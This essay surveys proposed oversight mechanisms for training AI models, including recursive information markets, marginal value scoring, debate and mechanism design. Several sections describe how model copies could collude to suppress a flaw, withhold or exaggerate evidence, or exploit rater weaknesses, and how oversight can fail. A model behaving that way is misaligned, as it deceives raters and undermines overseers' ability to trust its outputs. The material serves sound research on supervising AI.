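4. The agent at the deepest level makes its purchases first. What it buys goes up to the level above, and it forgets the rest.
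5. Each higher level chooses with the help of everything bought below it. The buyer makes the original decision last, using everything bought at any level.

At each level, the agent also considers how a purchase could affect every later decision, including the original one. In the meal example, the agent buys the fact about boiling because it will be useful when choosing what to eat, and the buyer eats boiled legumes. In the drug example, the agent learns about the flaw before paying for the trial result and turns down any price close to 0.31.

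Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh think the simpler protocol is enough when all sellers have the same information, as copies of one AI model would. The recursive version is for markets where sellers have different information. They have built a working server for the recursive version, where people or programs can answer questions for money. A language model inspects the answers before the asker sees them. They suggest using the server for product inspections, fact-checks of web pages and arguments about forecasts.

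### What the optimality theorem covers

The recursive protocol does not make the best possible decisions given all the information on offer, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain. Suppose a buyer pays $1 for a fact-check, which confirms that a $6 report is sound, and then buys the report. In hindsight, the $1 was wasted, because the buyer could have bought the report alone and made the same decision. The same is true of any purchase whose only use was to help choose another, so the protocol will often look wasteful afterward.

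Their theorem instead concerns the buyer's expected result before any offers arrive. After subtracting what the buyer pays for information, this result is at least as good under the recursive protocol as under any other admissible one. A protocol is admissible if each decision uses only information that the buyer has bought to help with it. This rules out reading every offer and acting on the information without paying, which would serve the buyer better but leave the sellers with nothing.

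The proof starts with any admissible protocol and replaces its choices one at a time with those of the recursive protocol, from the original decision down to the deepest purchase. Each replacement is the option with the highest expected payoff given what the agent knows at that point, so no replacement lowers the expected payoff.

The theorem applies only to the buyer. It compares protocols that receive the same offers, so it doesn't show that informers would make better offers under one protocol than under another. It also assumes that the buyer updates beliefs perfectly and has accurate expectations about what the market might offer. The models in the Bazaar fell well short of that, since they changed their purchases when someone reordered the options. The buyer's payoff also leaves out the compute and time that inspection takes. If inspection took neither, the buyer would want to keep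 adding levels.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider the recursive protocol unsuitable for training because producing the answers takes too much computation. A vendor in the Bazaar only has to find an existing passage, so little work is wasted if its quote goes unsold, but an AI model has to write each answer from scratch. If five informers answer each question and the recursion goes down four levels, one decision requires 20 new answers, and the buyer may purchase only a few of them. The earlier post had suggested using "basically this exact protocol" in place of RLHF. For training, the 2026 paper instead has copies of one model add statements in turn and rewards each copy for how much its statement improved the decision. Pallavi Sudhir lists training on feedback from recursive information markets as a current project.

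### How information escapes

Deleting the buyer's session doesn't protect a seller if whoever runs the agent keeps a copy of what it read. Stephenson and colleagues, like Schlegel and Sun, propose running the agents in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The hardware also issues a certificate showing which program is running, so a seller can check that the program deletes what it doesn't buy. Attackers have still extracted secrets from such hardware by watching how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses.

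Stephenson and colleagues would therefore split a secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief needs a certain number of them to cooperate. Their formula gives the value of the most valuable secret that this split can protect. Suppose three providers would have to collude, each has a 50% chance of getting caught, and the penalty for each is $1 million. The chance that none is caught is 1 in 8, so collusion pays only if the secret is worth more than $21 million.

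Sellers also have to believe in the protection. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten, scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an unprotected setting and 0.45 when it described a secure one. When the agent could also run a security check, a pass left the average nearly unchanged at 0.47, while a failure cut it to 0.09.

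All ten models revealed less after a failed security check, but their responses to a passed check varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed about 71% less than when the prompt only stated that the hardware was secure. A market that buys from models that reveal less after a pass could lose good information even if its hardware worked perfectly. However, the hardware and checks in this experiment were fictional, and a model may reveal less for reasons other than distrust.

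Secure inspection also does not stop buyers from sharing information after the sale. The engineer can forward the report to a colleague, who then has no reason to buy it. Economists call benefits to people outside the deal positive externalities. Because the seller is not paid for these benefits, it may earn much less than the information is worth to everyone who uses it.

Buying information can reveal something about it, even if the buyer never shares it. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir's post, people are much more likely to buy evidence that Bigfoot exists than evidence that it doesn't, so anyone who sees the purchase can guess what the evidence shows.

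A refusal to buy can reveal as much. Suppose the engineer plans to keep the bridge open and knows that the consultant is selling the results of a safety inspection. Her agent buys the results if they show the bridge is unsafe, but declines them at any price if they show it is sound, because then they wouldn't change her plan. When the agent declines, she can conclude that the bridge is sound without paying the consultant. He is paid only if the bridge is unsafe, even though she would have wanted to know either way.

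Pallavi Sudhir suspects that this kind of leak matters less for ideas than for answers. A refusal can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, but if the consultant had offered a new design for the bridge, the engineer would have learned almost nothing about the design from a refusal. Sudhir also expects leaks to be easier to control in training, where the developer decides which rater or model sees what.

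The recursive protocol adds another way for information to leak, because advice about a purchase can reveal what is for sale. If the agent buys the advice "the claim that the bridge's main cable has corroded is false" and then declines to buy the claim, the engineer still learns what the claim was. The server's to-do list, as copied on Ecosyste.ms' *infonomy-server* page, includes hiding such advice from the buyer even after they have paid for it. That would protect the seller, but the optimality theorem assumes that the buyer keeps everything it has bought. For example, a buyer who turned down the warning that legumes are toxic would also lose the fact about boiling.

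## Scoring each statement by how much it improved the decision

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the marginal value mechanism for training. The rater uses every statement without buying any separately, and the copies of the model get their rewards only after the last copy has made its statement. The mechanism extends *AI safety via market making* from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions.

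### Waiting for the last statement

The mechanism works as follows:

1. The rater says what they would do without help.
2. A copy of the model makes a statement, and the rater says what they would do now.
3. Other copies add statements in the same way, until one expects that nothing it could say would earn more than silence.
4. The rater, who has now heard everything, estimates how well each of these choices would turn out.
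5. Each copy receives the improvement that its statement made, less the statement's price.

Let s₁, s₂, … be the statements and U(a) the payoff from an action a. The rater's choice after n statements is the action that looks best at that point:

aₙ = the action a that maximizes E[U(a) | s₁, …, sₙ].

If the nth statement has the price pₙ, the copy that made it receives

Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | all statements] − pₙ.

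In the market Pallavi Sudhir proposed earlier, the seller received the price when the sale was made. Here the price is deducted instead, which discourages copies from reciting everything they know.

Suppose an engineer plans to keep a bridge open, and each statement costs 1.

| Statement | Engineer's choice | Payoff, estimated at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep it open | 10 | |
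| "A beam has cracked" | Close it | 4 | 4 − 10 − 1 = −7 |
| "Contractors have since replaced the beam" | Keep it open | 10 | 10 − 4 − 1 = +5 |

The first copy loses 7 even though its statement was true and the engineer found it convincing. She only compares two actions, using the same information for both, and doesn't have to grade either statement.

A third copy that repeated the second one's point would lose 1, because her choice would stay the same. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters in a simulation of prediction markets, where a monitor gathered evidence about how each contract should pay out. When the monitor earned money for every report instead of for new evidence, it filled the record with repeats. The number of contracts that paid out wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world of up to 60 contracts.

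The rewards in the marginal value mechanism add up to the total improvement in the decision minus the prices, for a total of −2 in the bridge example. A copy therefore can't earn more by splitting its evidence into small pieces, unlike the seller in Grace's scheme for buying the truth from a liar.

### A persuasive claim and its missing context

The badly run drug trial shows what the delay changes. Learning that the trial succeeded raises the forecast from 10% to 40%, and learning of the flaw lowers it to 20%. The forecaster's payoff is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, and the statements are free. The last column of the table averages over the two outcomes, weighting them by her probability at the time of payment.

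| Statement and time of payment | Gain if the drug works | Gain if it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone, at once | +1.386 | −0.405 | +0.311 |
| Success and flaw together, at once | +0.693 | −0.118 | +0.044 |
| Success, at the end | +1.386 | −0.405 | −0.047 |
| Flaw, at the end | −0.693 | +0.288 | +0.092 |

If the reward comes immediately, the model gets a higher reward by leaving out the flaw. If the reward comes at the end, a copy that mentioned only the success loses 0.047 once another copy points out the flaw, and that second copy gains 0.092.

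Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report only the gains when the event happens, such as log 0.4 − log 0.1. Their definition requires the expected gain, which is much smaller, but the conclusion is the same either way.

The delay matters because the model knows more than the forecaster. In the paper's full example, a successful trial turns out to be sound two times in three, so news of a success would raise the forecast to 50%. Suppose a second copy always reveals whether the trial was sound. The copy that announced the success then receives 0.490 if it was and −0.047 if it wasn't, which averages 0.311, the same as an immediate reward. The delay therefore doesn't change the expected reward of a model that doesn't know about the flaw, but a model that does know expects to lose 0.047.

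The example also assumes that the forecaster infers nothing from what the first statement leaves out. If the trial had been sound, a seller who was paid immediately would have said so, because stating both facts would have earned 0.511. A forecaster who knew that the seller had checked the trial could treat silence about its soundness as a sign of a flaw. Raters often don't know what a model has left out, so they can't rely on this inference.

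*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Vincent Conitzer, 2009) had already proposed this kind of payment for questions whose outcome eventually becomes known. Each agent reports its information and receives the resulting change in the forecast's score. Whoever revealed the trial's success would gain 1.386 if the drug worked and lose 0.405 if it didn't. The marginal value mechanism uses the rater's final opinion instead of the outcome, so the rewards will be wrong if that opinion is wrong.

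### Why the number of speakers must stay open

Unlike debate, which is zero-sum, the marginal value mechanism lets two debaters both gain by cooperating. If exactly two copies speak about the drug, they earn a total of 0.311 when the second keeps quiet about the flaw and 0.044 when it speaks up. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that any fixed group could collude in this way to maximize its total reward. The researchers would allow as many speakers as needed, so that a newcomer could always earn 0.092 by exposing the flaw.

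A fixed number would cause trouble even without collusion, because the last speaker would know that nobody could answer. It could mention the trial's success, leave out the flaw and keep the 0.311.

Leaving the number open may still not prevent collusion, because the newcomer is another copy of the same model. Whether the copies collude depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Reinforcement learning often credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. If a developer treated the whole exchange as one episode, the model would learn to maximize the total reward, which is higher when every copy ignores the flaw. To prevent this, each copy has to learn only from its own reward, which resembles the myopia that Hubinger requires in market making. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which language models tacitly colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to.

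The self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues also rewards improvements, measuring them against a later opinion instead of the truth. But its proof assumes that participants have independent evidence, so it doesn't apply to copies of one model, which all have the same information.

### A first statement that nobody can profitably answer

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh ask what the copies would say in equilibrium if each one chose its best statement at every point in the exchange. They say that a statement "extends" the earlier ones if it would earn at least zero, using only what the rater knows right after hearing it. The first statement is "inextensible" if no other statement extends it, or if every extension has a reply that settles the matter. With square brackets for "inextensible", the definition is

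[s₁] if, for every s₂ that extends s₁, some s₃ extends (s₁, s₂) and [s₁, s₂, s₃].

According to the theorem, the first copy makes an inextensible statement and all the others stay silent. If several statements are inextensible, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable by itself. In the drug example, it mentions the success and the flaw together and earns 0.044. The second copy never has to speak, because the first mentions the flaw to avoid being corrected.

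The definition has a flaw, which is easiest to see when statements are free. The rater changes a choice only when another one looks better, so a free statement always earns at least zero at the moment the rater hears it. An irrelevant remark earns exactly zero, which is enough to count as an extension. Silence also earns zero, whatever other statements cost, so every statement can be extended. The chain of replies therefore never ends, no statement meets the definition, and the first copy has no options to choose from.

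This is easy to repair by requiring an extension to earn more than zero and assuming that copies stay silent when they have nothing to gain. The proof still has a gap. It assumes the second copy is deterred whenever the third has a profitable reply, but a reply can build on a statement instead of refuting it. Suppose the second copy's statement improves the decision by 3 and the third's by another 2. Both copies profit, so the second still has an incentive to speak.

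A further argument closes the gap. The second copy could have made both statements itself and earned 5. If the third copy's reply would have settled the matter, the combined statement settles it too. So the second copy had a profitable extension with no profitable answer, and the first statement was not inextensible. The theorem then holds, provided that the model has a limited number of facts, copies can make statements of any length, and the price of a combined statement is the sum of the prices of its parts. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume the last of these conditions.

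Combining statements also matters when two facts are useful only together. Suppose the bridge's new beam came from batch 7, and batch 7 failed a strength test. Neither fact alone would change the engineer's mind, so whoever speaks first earns nothing and whoever adds the second fact gets the whole reward. Chen and Waggoner prove in *Informational Substitutes* (2017) that when traders in a prediction market have strongly complementary information, like these two facts, they hold it back, each waiting until the trader before them has had a last chance to trade. A copy that knows both facts can avoid the problem by stating both, but models with different information can't.

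When statements are free, the repaired theorem implies that the first copy has to lead the rater to the choice they would make if they knew everything the model knows. If the rater would choose differently, the next copy could reveal everything and earn a reward for the improvement, and the first copy would lose out.

The result applies to the rater's choice but not to her other beliefs. Suppose the engineer should close the bridge if the risk of collapse is above 1%, and the risk is 5% given everything the model knows. The first copy could select true facts that suggest 30%, because this makes its warning look more valuable. No other copy would gain by correcting the exaggeration, since she would close the bridge either way. Holland and colleagues found a similar loophole in honest debates.

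The theorem also assumes that the rater updates beliefs perfectly. A person who gave too much weight to the latest statement would reward copies just for speaking last. A copy also has to be able to find the correction, but a model that builds an obfuscated argument may be unable to locate the flaw in it, and then no copy can earn the reward for exposing that flaw.

### When the truth costs too much to defend

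Ideally, the model would offer whatever information is best given everything it knows, and the rater would then act as if they were as well informed as the model. This ideal gives *Extrapolating Volition* its title. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that their mechanism can fall short of it when statements have prices.

In their example, the rater has two options, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. One way to picture it is a bridge that the engineer should close but plans to keep open:

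- The first fact, that the main cable shows corrosion, would persuade her to close it.
- The second, that last year's inspector rated the cable sound, would persuade her to keep it open after all.
- The third, a new scan showing that the inspector missed the damage, would persuade her to close it again. This fact costs 100.

Suppose mentioning the corrosion or the inspector reduces a copy's reward by 0.1, and mentioning the scan reduces it by 100. If the first copy mentions the corrosion, the second can mention the inspector and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The first copy's reward then falls to −1.1. A third copy could defend the warning with the scan, but it would earn 1 − 100 = −99, so it stays silent. The first copy predicts this and says nothing, so the engineer keeps a dangerous bridge open.

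Nobody in this example lies. The inspector did rate the cable sound, and the engineer draws a reasonable conclusion from what she has heard. The corrosion warning would have been correct and easy to give, but it goes unsaid because a misleading fact that is also easy to give can defeat it.

A cheaper scan would solve the problem. If it cost 0.5, a third copy could earn 0.5 by defending the warning. The second copy would then expect to lose by mentioning the inspector, so it would stay silent. The first copy would earn 0.9, and nobody would have to pay for the scan.

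Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how bad the first statement can be. If K stands for everything the model knows, the limit would have the form

E[value of the statement made | K] ≥ E[value of the best statement | K] − C,

where C measures the cost of defending the correct information. They have not proved it or given a formula for C, although they suggest using such a measure to compare oversight methods. Their example shows that the full cost of the defense would be a poor choice for C. It would allow a loss of 100 in a decision where only 1 is at stake. Any scan that costs more than 1 silences the first copy just as effectively, so a useful formula would have to take the stakes into account.

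A related mechanism does have a proven limit on what people can gain by withholding evidence. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that rewards traders for both forecasts and evidence. If no outside event can settle the question, the market collects a set number of pieces of evidence, then draws the answer at random, with better odds for answers that have more support. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the evidence affects the odds.

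With 1,000 pieces of evidence, two possible answers and a temperature of 1, a trader who withholds ten pieces can shift the chance that the market picks a given answer by at most half a percentage point. But at that temperature, even when all the evidence supports one answer, the market would pick it only 73% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the result more reliable but gives a trader more to gain by withholding evidence. Hossain and colleagues also assume that traders already have their evidence and pay nothing to acquire it, so their limit doesn't account for the cost of a scan.

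### Training that comes close

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh analyze the mechanism mathematically but do not report training a model with it. Pallavi Sudhir's current project on training with recursive information markets has no published results. Researchers have trained models with two other methods that each resemble part of the mechanism.

*A²TGPO* (2026) uses marginal rewards for questions with known answers. A model works on a question over several turns, calling tools. The reward for each turn before the last is the change in the probability that the model itself assigns to the right answer. This credits individual turns, which a single reward at the end can't do. But it needs an answer key, so it doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

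The other method delays the rater's judgment. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rated the advice right after the conversation. In RLHS, the evaluator first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the shopper bought had the resolution they needed. A larger language model acted as the evaluator during training.

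The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Utility in the table is −1 for a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
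| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one gave much worse advice. This is good evidence for delaying the reward until the rater knows more. However, the shoppers learned for certain whether the product met their needs, from a source that gained nothing by misleading them. Liang and colleagues argue that even a simulation by the AI itself can supply useful hindsight, as long as the chatbot's advice can't influence it. In the marginal value mechanism, hindsight comes from further copies of the same model, each of which can earn a reward by changing the rater's mind.

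## Whether the market contains debate and corrects the rater's incentives

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir called the market for training models "a generalized form of Debate, except with proper incentives for the human rater". This description contains two claims, one about the models and one about the person judging them, and either could be true without the other.

### Building a debate from market rules

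Suppose a traveler choosing between Alaska and Bali asks the market for help. A developer can turn the market into a debate with five rules:

1. Only two informers, Alice and Bob, can take part. Alice offers an argument for Alaska and Bob offers one for Bali.
2. Neither bids for attention, and each argument costs 2.
3. Before buying, the traveler's contractor asks which argument to buy. Alice and Bob take turns answering for free, up to a fixed number of statements.
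4. The contractor has to buy exactly one argument, and the traveler accepts its answer.
5. The developer pays the price and charges each informer 1 for taking part.

The winner ends up with 1 and the loser with −1, so the prize in effect comes from the loser. A rebuttal becomes information about another offer. For example, when Alice says the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, she gives the contractor a reason not to buy Bob's argument. The recursive inspection protocol has a similar structure. Each level is used to decide which offers from the level above are worth buying, so adding a level is like adding a turn to the debate.

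Debate is therefore one of the games that a developer can build from the market's parts. But the five rules remove most of what makes it a market. Newcomers can't enter, the price doesn't reflect how useful an argument is, and the contractor can't turn down both offers. Guarantees proved for debate don't automatically extend to the wider market.

### What changes when the loser doesn't pay

The PSPACE theorem relies on Bob looking for any reply that defeats Alice, which he does because he wins when she loses. If he instead earns the price of whatever he sells, he looks for what will sell for the most, whether or not it defeats her.

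Suppose Alice falsely tells a trucking company that a bridge has no toll. Bob could sell the company a correction worth 2, and it would then use another road. Or he could say nothing about the toll and sell a timetable of quiet hours on the bridge, which is worth 5 to a company that plans to cross it. If the company will consider only one offer from him, he sells the timetable. In a debate, he would have to show that Alice's claim is false to win.

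A third informer could still sell the correction, so the market relies on newcomers to do what an opponent does in debate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh face the same issue with marginal value scoring. They modeled their "inextensible" statement on debate's irrefutable argument, but a reply has to be profitable as well as effective, so an expensive correction may never appear. They describe what the first copy says in equilibrium but not which class of problems a weak judge can settle, so debate's PSPACE guarantee doesn't carry over.

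Another difference is that debaters are rewarded after the last statement, while an informer is paid at the sale. Recursive inspection narrows this difference for the original offers, because the contractor hears advice about them before buying. But the contractor must still decide whether to buy the deepest piece of advice without hearing any advice about it.

Competition can work without a zero-sum reward under some conditions. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI models whose aims and abilities the designer doesn't know. In one example, two models choose numbers, and each model's reward depends partly on the gap between the two numbers. Suppose the right number is 50, and one model prefers to go 10 too high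 and the other 10 too low. With one setting of the rewards, they choose 51 and 49. The gap of 2 is a tenth of the gap between their preferred numbers, so the reward formula can calculate both biases and almost cancel them. A stronger setting moves the answers to 50.1 and 49.9.

The designer has to know how the two models' biases are related, and the biases must point in opposite directions. Two copies of the same model would probably be biased in the same direction, and the designer would then learn nothing from the gap between their answers. Debate can use copies because its rewards give them opposing incentives.

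The table compares debate and market making with the original information market and the later marginal value mechanism.

| | Debate | Market making | Information market | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns a reward | The winning debater | The predictor and the adversary | An informer that makes a sale | Each copy that improves the decision |
| For what | Persuading the judge | Forecasting the human's final belief (predictor) or moving the forecast (adversary) | The price, less the bid for attention | The improvement, less the statement's price |
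| When | After the last statement | After the final belief (predictor) or each new forecast (adversary) | At the sale | After the last statement |
| Who pays | The losing debater | The developer | The rater | The developer |
| What the human must do well | Pick the better-defended answer | Reach a sound belief from the arguments | Care about the decision and value information correctly | Update beliefs correctly and estimate how each choice would turn out |
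| What the human earns | Nothing tied to the verdict | Nothing tied to the belief | The payoff from the decision, plus bids, less prices | Nothing tied to the estimates |

Only the information market gives the human a financial reason to decide well, which was supposed to be its improvement on debate. A developer who trains with marginal value scoring instead, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh advise, loses that incentive.

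The agent score difference could help test the claim about the models, because it measures how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their software so other researchers can add mechanisms, but their published comparison includes no market. In their tests, debate rewarded honesty more strongly when the debaters were more persuasive, while consultancy showed no significant trend. A market meant to supervise stronger models would need to show the same pattern as debate.

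### Where the rater's payoff comes from

In the earlier example of a sale, good information raised the rater's payoff from 10 to 18, but someone has to supply that payoff. Pallavi Sudhir's program sketch adds bids to the rater's wealth and subtracts prices, but adds nothing when a decision turns out well. A rater who cared only about this balance would collect bids and never buy anything, so the reason to judge carefully has to come from outside the market.

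The rater's incentive to be careful could come from a personal stake in the decision. An engineer who is responsible for a bridge's safety wants good information about it, whether or not anyone pays her to be careful. When a commenter asked how a market's currency could capture what people care about, Pallavi Sudhir answered that humans should be the consumers. Consumers can be fooled, but on this view they will buy from any oversight method that works, and AI models will learn to expect that.

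This assumes that consumers can recognize a method that works. Track records might help, but someone has to build them from questions with known answers. Having a stake also makes people want the truth without making them better at spotting it. In the RLHS experiment, people rated bad shopping advice almost as highly as good advice until they learned how the purchase had turned out.

Many questions also have no suitable buyer. Checking an enormous proof may benefit thousands of people, none of whom gains enough to pay for the work. Other questions have buyers whose interests conflict with other people's. A factory owner looking for a way around pollution limits may take care to buy accurate information, but the people downstream would prefer that the owner couldn't buy it from the model.

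An employer could instead create the payoff by checking decisions later and paying a bonus for correct ones. Information is then worth whatever it adds to the rater's expected bonus. Random audits extend the incentive to questions that the employer could check but usually doesn't. They don't work for a research plan whose results will take 15 years, or a question about values that has no answer key.

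Raters can be paid for agreeing with other raters even on these questions, but this changes what information they want to buy. Suppose a rater earns $1 for matching the majority. One informer offers evidence about the question, and another offers a poll showing that 70% of raters have said yes. The rater may well prefer the poll, and training would then reward models for reporting other raters' answers instead of facts about the world.

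Comparing answers may work better for models than for people. In another example by Bergemann and colleagues, two models each receive a private signal. Half the time both signals are high, and otherwise one is high and the other low. The developer wants the models to act only when both signals are high, but each model always prefers to act. Each model reports its signal, and the developer scores the report by how well it predicts the other model's report. If the other model is honest, an honest report scores 2/9 of a point more than a lie, whichever signal the model received.

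A developer can multiply such a score until it outweighs the model's other incentives, because larger rewards for a model need not cost money, unlike larger bonuses for raters. But the developer must know what probabilities a model with each signal assigns to the other model's signal. Honest reporting also isn't the only equilibrium. If one model always reports a high signal and the other always reports a low one, neither can raise its score by switching, and the developer learns nothing from their reports.

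Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen in which an expert model supplied the predictions. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive. The method worked better when the participating models were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for supervising models stronger than their judges.

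An employer might want to combine several incentives, but they can work against each other. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that earlier work on markets and competitions had shown that scoring rules can conflict with a stake in the decision. For instance, an engineer who wants a bridge closed has a reason to overstate the danger even if a scoring rule rewards her for honesty.

### If the answer can be checked, why not train on it?

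An employer that can check the rater's decision against a known answer can also reward the model directly for giving that answer, so it needs neither a debate nor a market. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained directly on the answer key was more accurate than the one trained through debate. The objection therefore seems right for questions that are easy to check.

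A defender of the market could reply that checked questions teach habits that carry over to unchecked ones. For raters, this is plausible. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. A judge might learn, for example, to wait for a reply before trusting a striking quotation, which would still be useful when nobody knows the answer. The researchers warn, though, that such feedback may not be available when developers train or deploy real systems.

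It's less clear that good habits would carry over in models. A model could learn to be accurate about arithmetic because someone checks it, but only persuasive about policy because nobody can. Kenton and colleagues warn that results on tasks involving value judgments or ambiguous answers may differ from those on their mathematics problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues likewise caution that mechanisms may do well in their tests only because the questions have known answers.

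Even if habits do carry over to new questions, the case for adding a market depends on whether learning to provide useful information to a skeptical buyer carries over better than learning to give correct answers. A model trained directly on answer keys might carry its accuracy over too. None of the experiments described so far tests which carries over better.

### Bids as side payments

Debaters pay the judge nothing, but in the market every informer that wins the rater's attention pays the rater for it, whether its information is true or false. If each winning bid is 1 and considering an offer takes effort worth 0.2 to the rater, the rater gains 80 by considering 100 offers and buying none.

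Competition between informers can also reward a rater for being gullible. Suppose several informers have the same misleading claim and each would charge 6 for it. If one rater's contractor buys such claims nine times in ten, an informer can expect to earn 5.4 by offering it. Informers who know this will bid close to 5.4 for the rater's attention. A careful rater whose contractor buys such claims three times in ten will attract bids of only about 1.8.

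Bids then roughly equal what each rater spends on average. The gullible rater pays 5.4 and the careful one pays 1.8, and each gets back what they paid. The bids therefore refund the prices that were meant to make raters selective. Only the payoff from the decision still penalizes the gullible rater, and a hired rater may not have that payoff.

A developer could keep the bids and pay raters a flat fee for reading. Informers would still lose money on junk offers, but raters would gain nothing by attracting such offers.

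This change would also make collusion between raters and informers harder. Suppose the developer gives each rater a budget of 6 per task and takes back whatever is left. An informer bids 3 for attention, and the rater spends the whole budget on its worthless statement. The informer gains 3, the rater keeps the bid of 3, and the developer loses 6. The rater and informer don't need an explicit agreement, because training would teach the informer to bid more for raters who usually buy. If the rater had to spend their own money, the sale of a worthless statement could not leave both of them better off.

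Side payments can happen in debate. For example, a debater who answers "What is 2 + 2?" with a plan for saving humanity is offering the judge something valuable in return for a vote. But debate has no built-in way for debaters to pay the judge.

Unequal wealth causes another problem. If one rater will pay 100 for advice about a yacht and another can afford only 2 for advice about a medicine, a model rewarded by revenue gets a much larger reward for helping the yacht buyer. Pallavi Sudhir argues in the same discussion that a virtual market can remove many real-world market failures by design, and a developer could give all raters equal play-money budgets. But prices would then reflect the stakes less accurately, because a rater with a minor problem could spend as much as one facing a medical decision.

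### When the overseer has a bias too

Even a careful rater with a real stake may want something different from what the public wants. Bergemann and colleagues study this with a weak AI overseer that knows a stronger model's bias but also has its own. The right action is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model favors a number 0.3 too high, and the overseer favors one 0.1 too high. The public's loss is the square of the error.

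If the overseer can only approve the model's action or replace it with a fixed default, it approves, and the public loses 0.09. If it can set the model's rewards, it removes all of the model's bias except the 0.1 it prefers, and the public loses only 0.01. But when the model is unbiased, an overseer that sets rewards introduces an error of 0.1. If the model has the 0.3 bias only some of the time and is otherwise unbiased, setting rewards is better than simple approval when the bias occurs more than one time in nine. Near that frequency, a middle option, limiting the model's range of actions, is slightly better than both.

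A debate judge only picks a winner, while a rater in an information market chooses the goal, and the model earns more by serving that goal better. The market may therefore lead the model to serve the rater's own interests more fully than debate would, which is good when those interests match the public's and bad when they don't.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a way to remove the overseer's bias without paying it or knowing exactly what the bias is. The overseer must pick from a fixed menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the model might have. The right schedule cancels the model's bias completely, while a wrong one leads the model to take an extreme action in some situations. For example, if the overseer picks the schedule for a bias of 0.2 when the true bias is 0.3, the model takes the extreme action whenever the right number is above 0.9. The overseer dislikes this more than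 it likes the remaining bias, so it does best by picking the right schedule.

An honest mistake has the same effect as a lie, though. An overseer that misjudges the bias by 0.01 triggers the extreme action about 1% of the time, which could be unacceptable if that action is dangerous. The example also assumes that the overseer learns the model's bias without effort, so it addresses raters' conflicts of interest but not their carelessness.

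### A debate judge with something to lose

An employer could keep debate and pay the judge according to a scoring rule. The experiment by Michael and colleagues came close to this, although no money depended on the scores. Each extra round lowered a judge's score by a few points, so judges were in effect trading points for information at a fixed rate. This resembles an information market inside a debate, but without bids or a seller who profits from the trade.

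The judges were right 84% of the time in debate, compared with 74% in consultancy. The judges were scored in both conditions, so this comparison doesn't measure what the scoring added. They also seem to have gathered too little information. In 33% of their mistakes, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters couldn't respond to their final reasoning.

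The debaters' rewards also need care, because they could encourage debaters to keep the judge confused. In this experiment, each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. If the judge ends at 50%, both debaters score −1. If the judge ends at 90% for one side, that side scores about −0.15 and the other about −3.32. Two evenly matched debaters would therefore both prefer an undecided judge to an equal chance of winning or losing by that margin. Making each score proportional to the probability itself would remove this shared interest, because the two scores would always add up to the same total.

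If audits determine the rater's payoff in a market, the same audits can give a paid debate judge the same incentive, without bids or a market price. Debate may also make more questions auditable. An employer may be unable to check a proof thousands of pages long but could ask an expert to check the one step where the debate ended. The judge would then have a reason to judge that step carefully, even if nobody knew whether the whole proof was right.

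Careful checking matters more when a judge has to do it repeatedly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies a person who may make mistakes while questioning an AI model's answer through a series of small checks. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true one another chance to fail. If the model always answers adequately and the person does each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim has about a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. If the person is correct 99.5% of the time, that chance rises to about 90%.

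A judge could also follow a rule announced before the debate. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or hurt productivity. The politician believes that 32 of 40 historical cases support one side and eight support the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. Each economist must submit four genuine cases, which both can do.

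In one of their methods, the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible set of four cases, then sides with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, and the wrong economist, with eight cases, can form 70. The wrong economist therefore has the highest-ranked set only about 0.2% of the time. If each submitted one case instead of four, the wrong economist would win 20% of the time.

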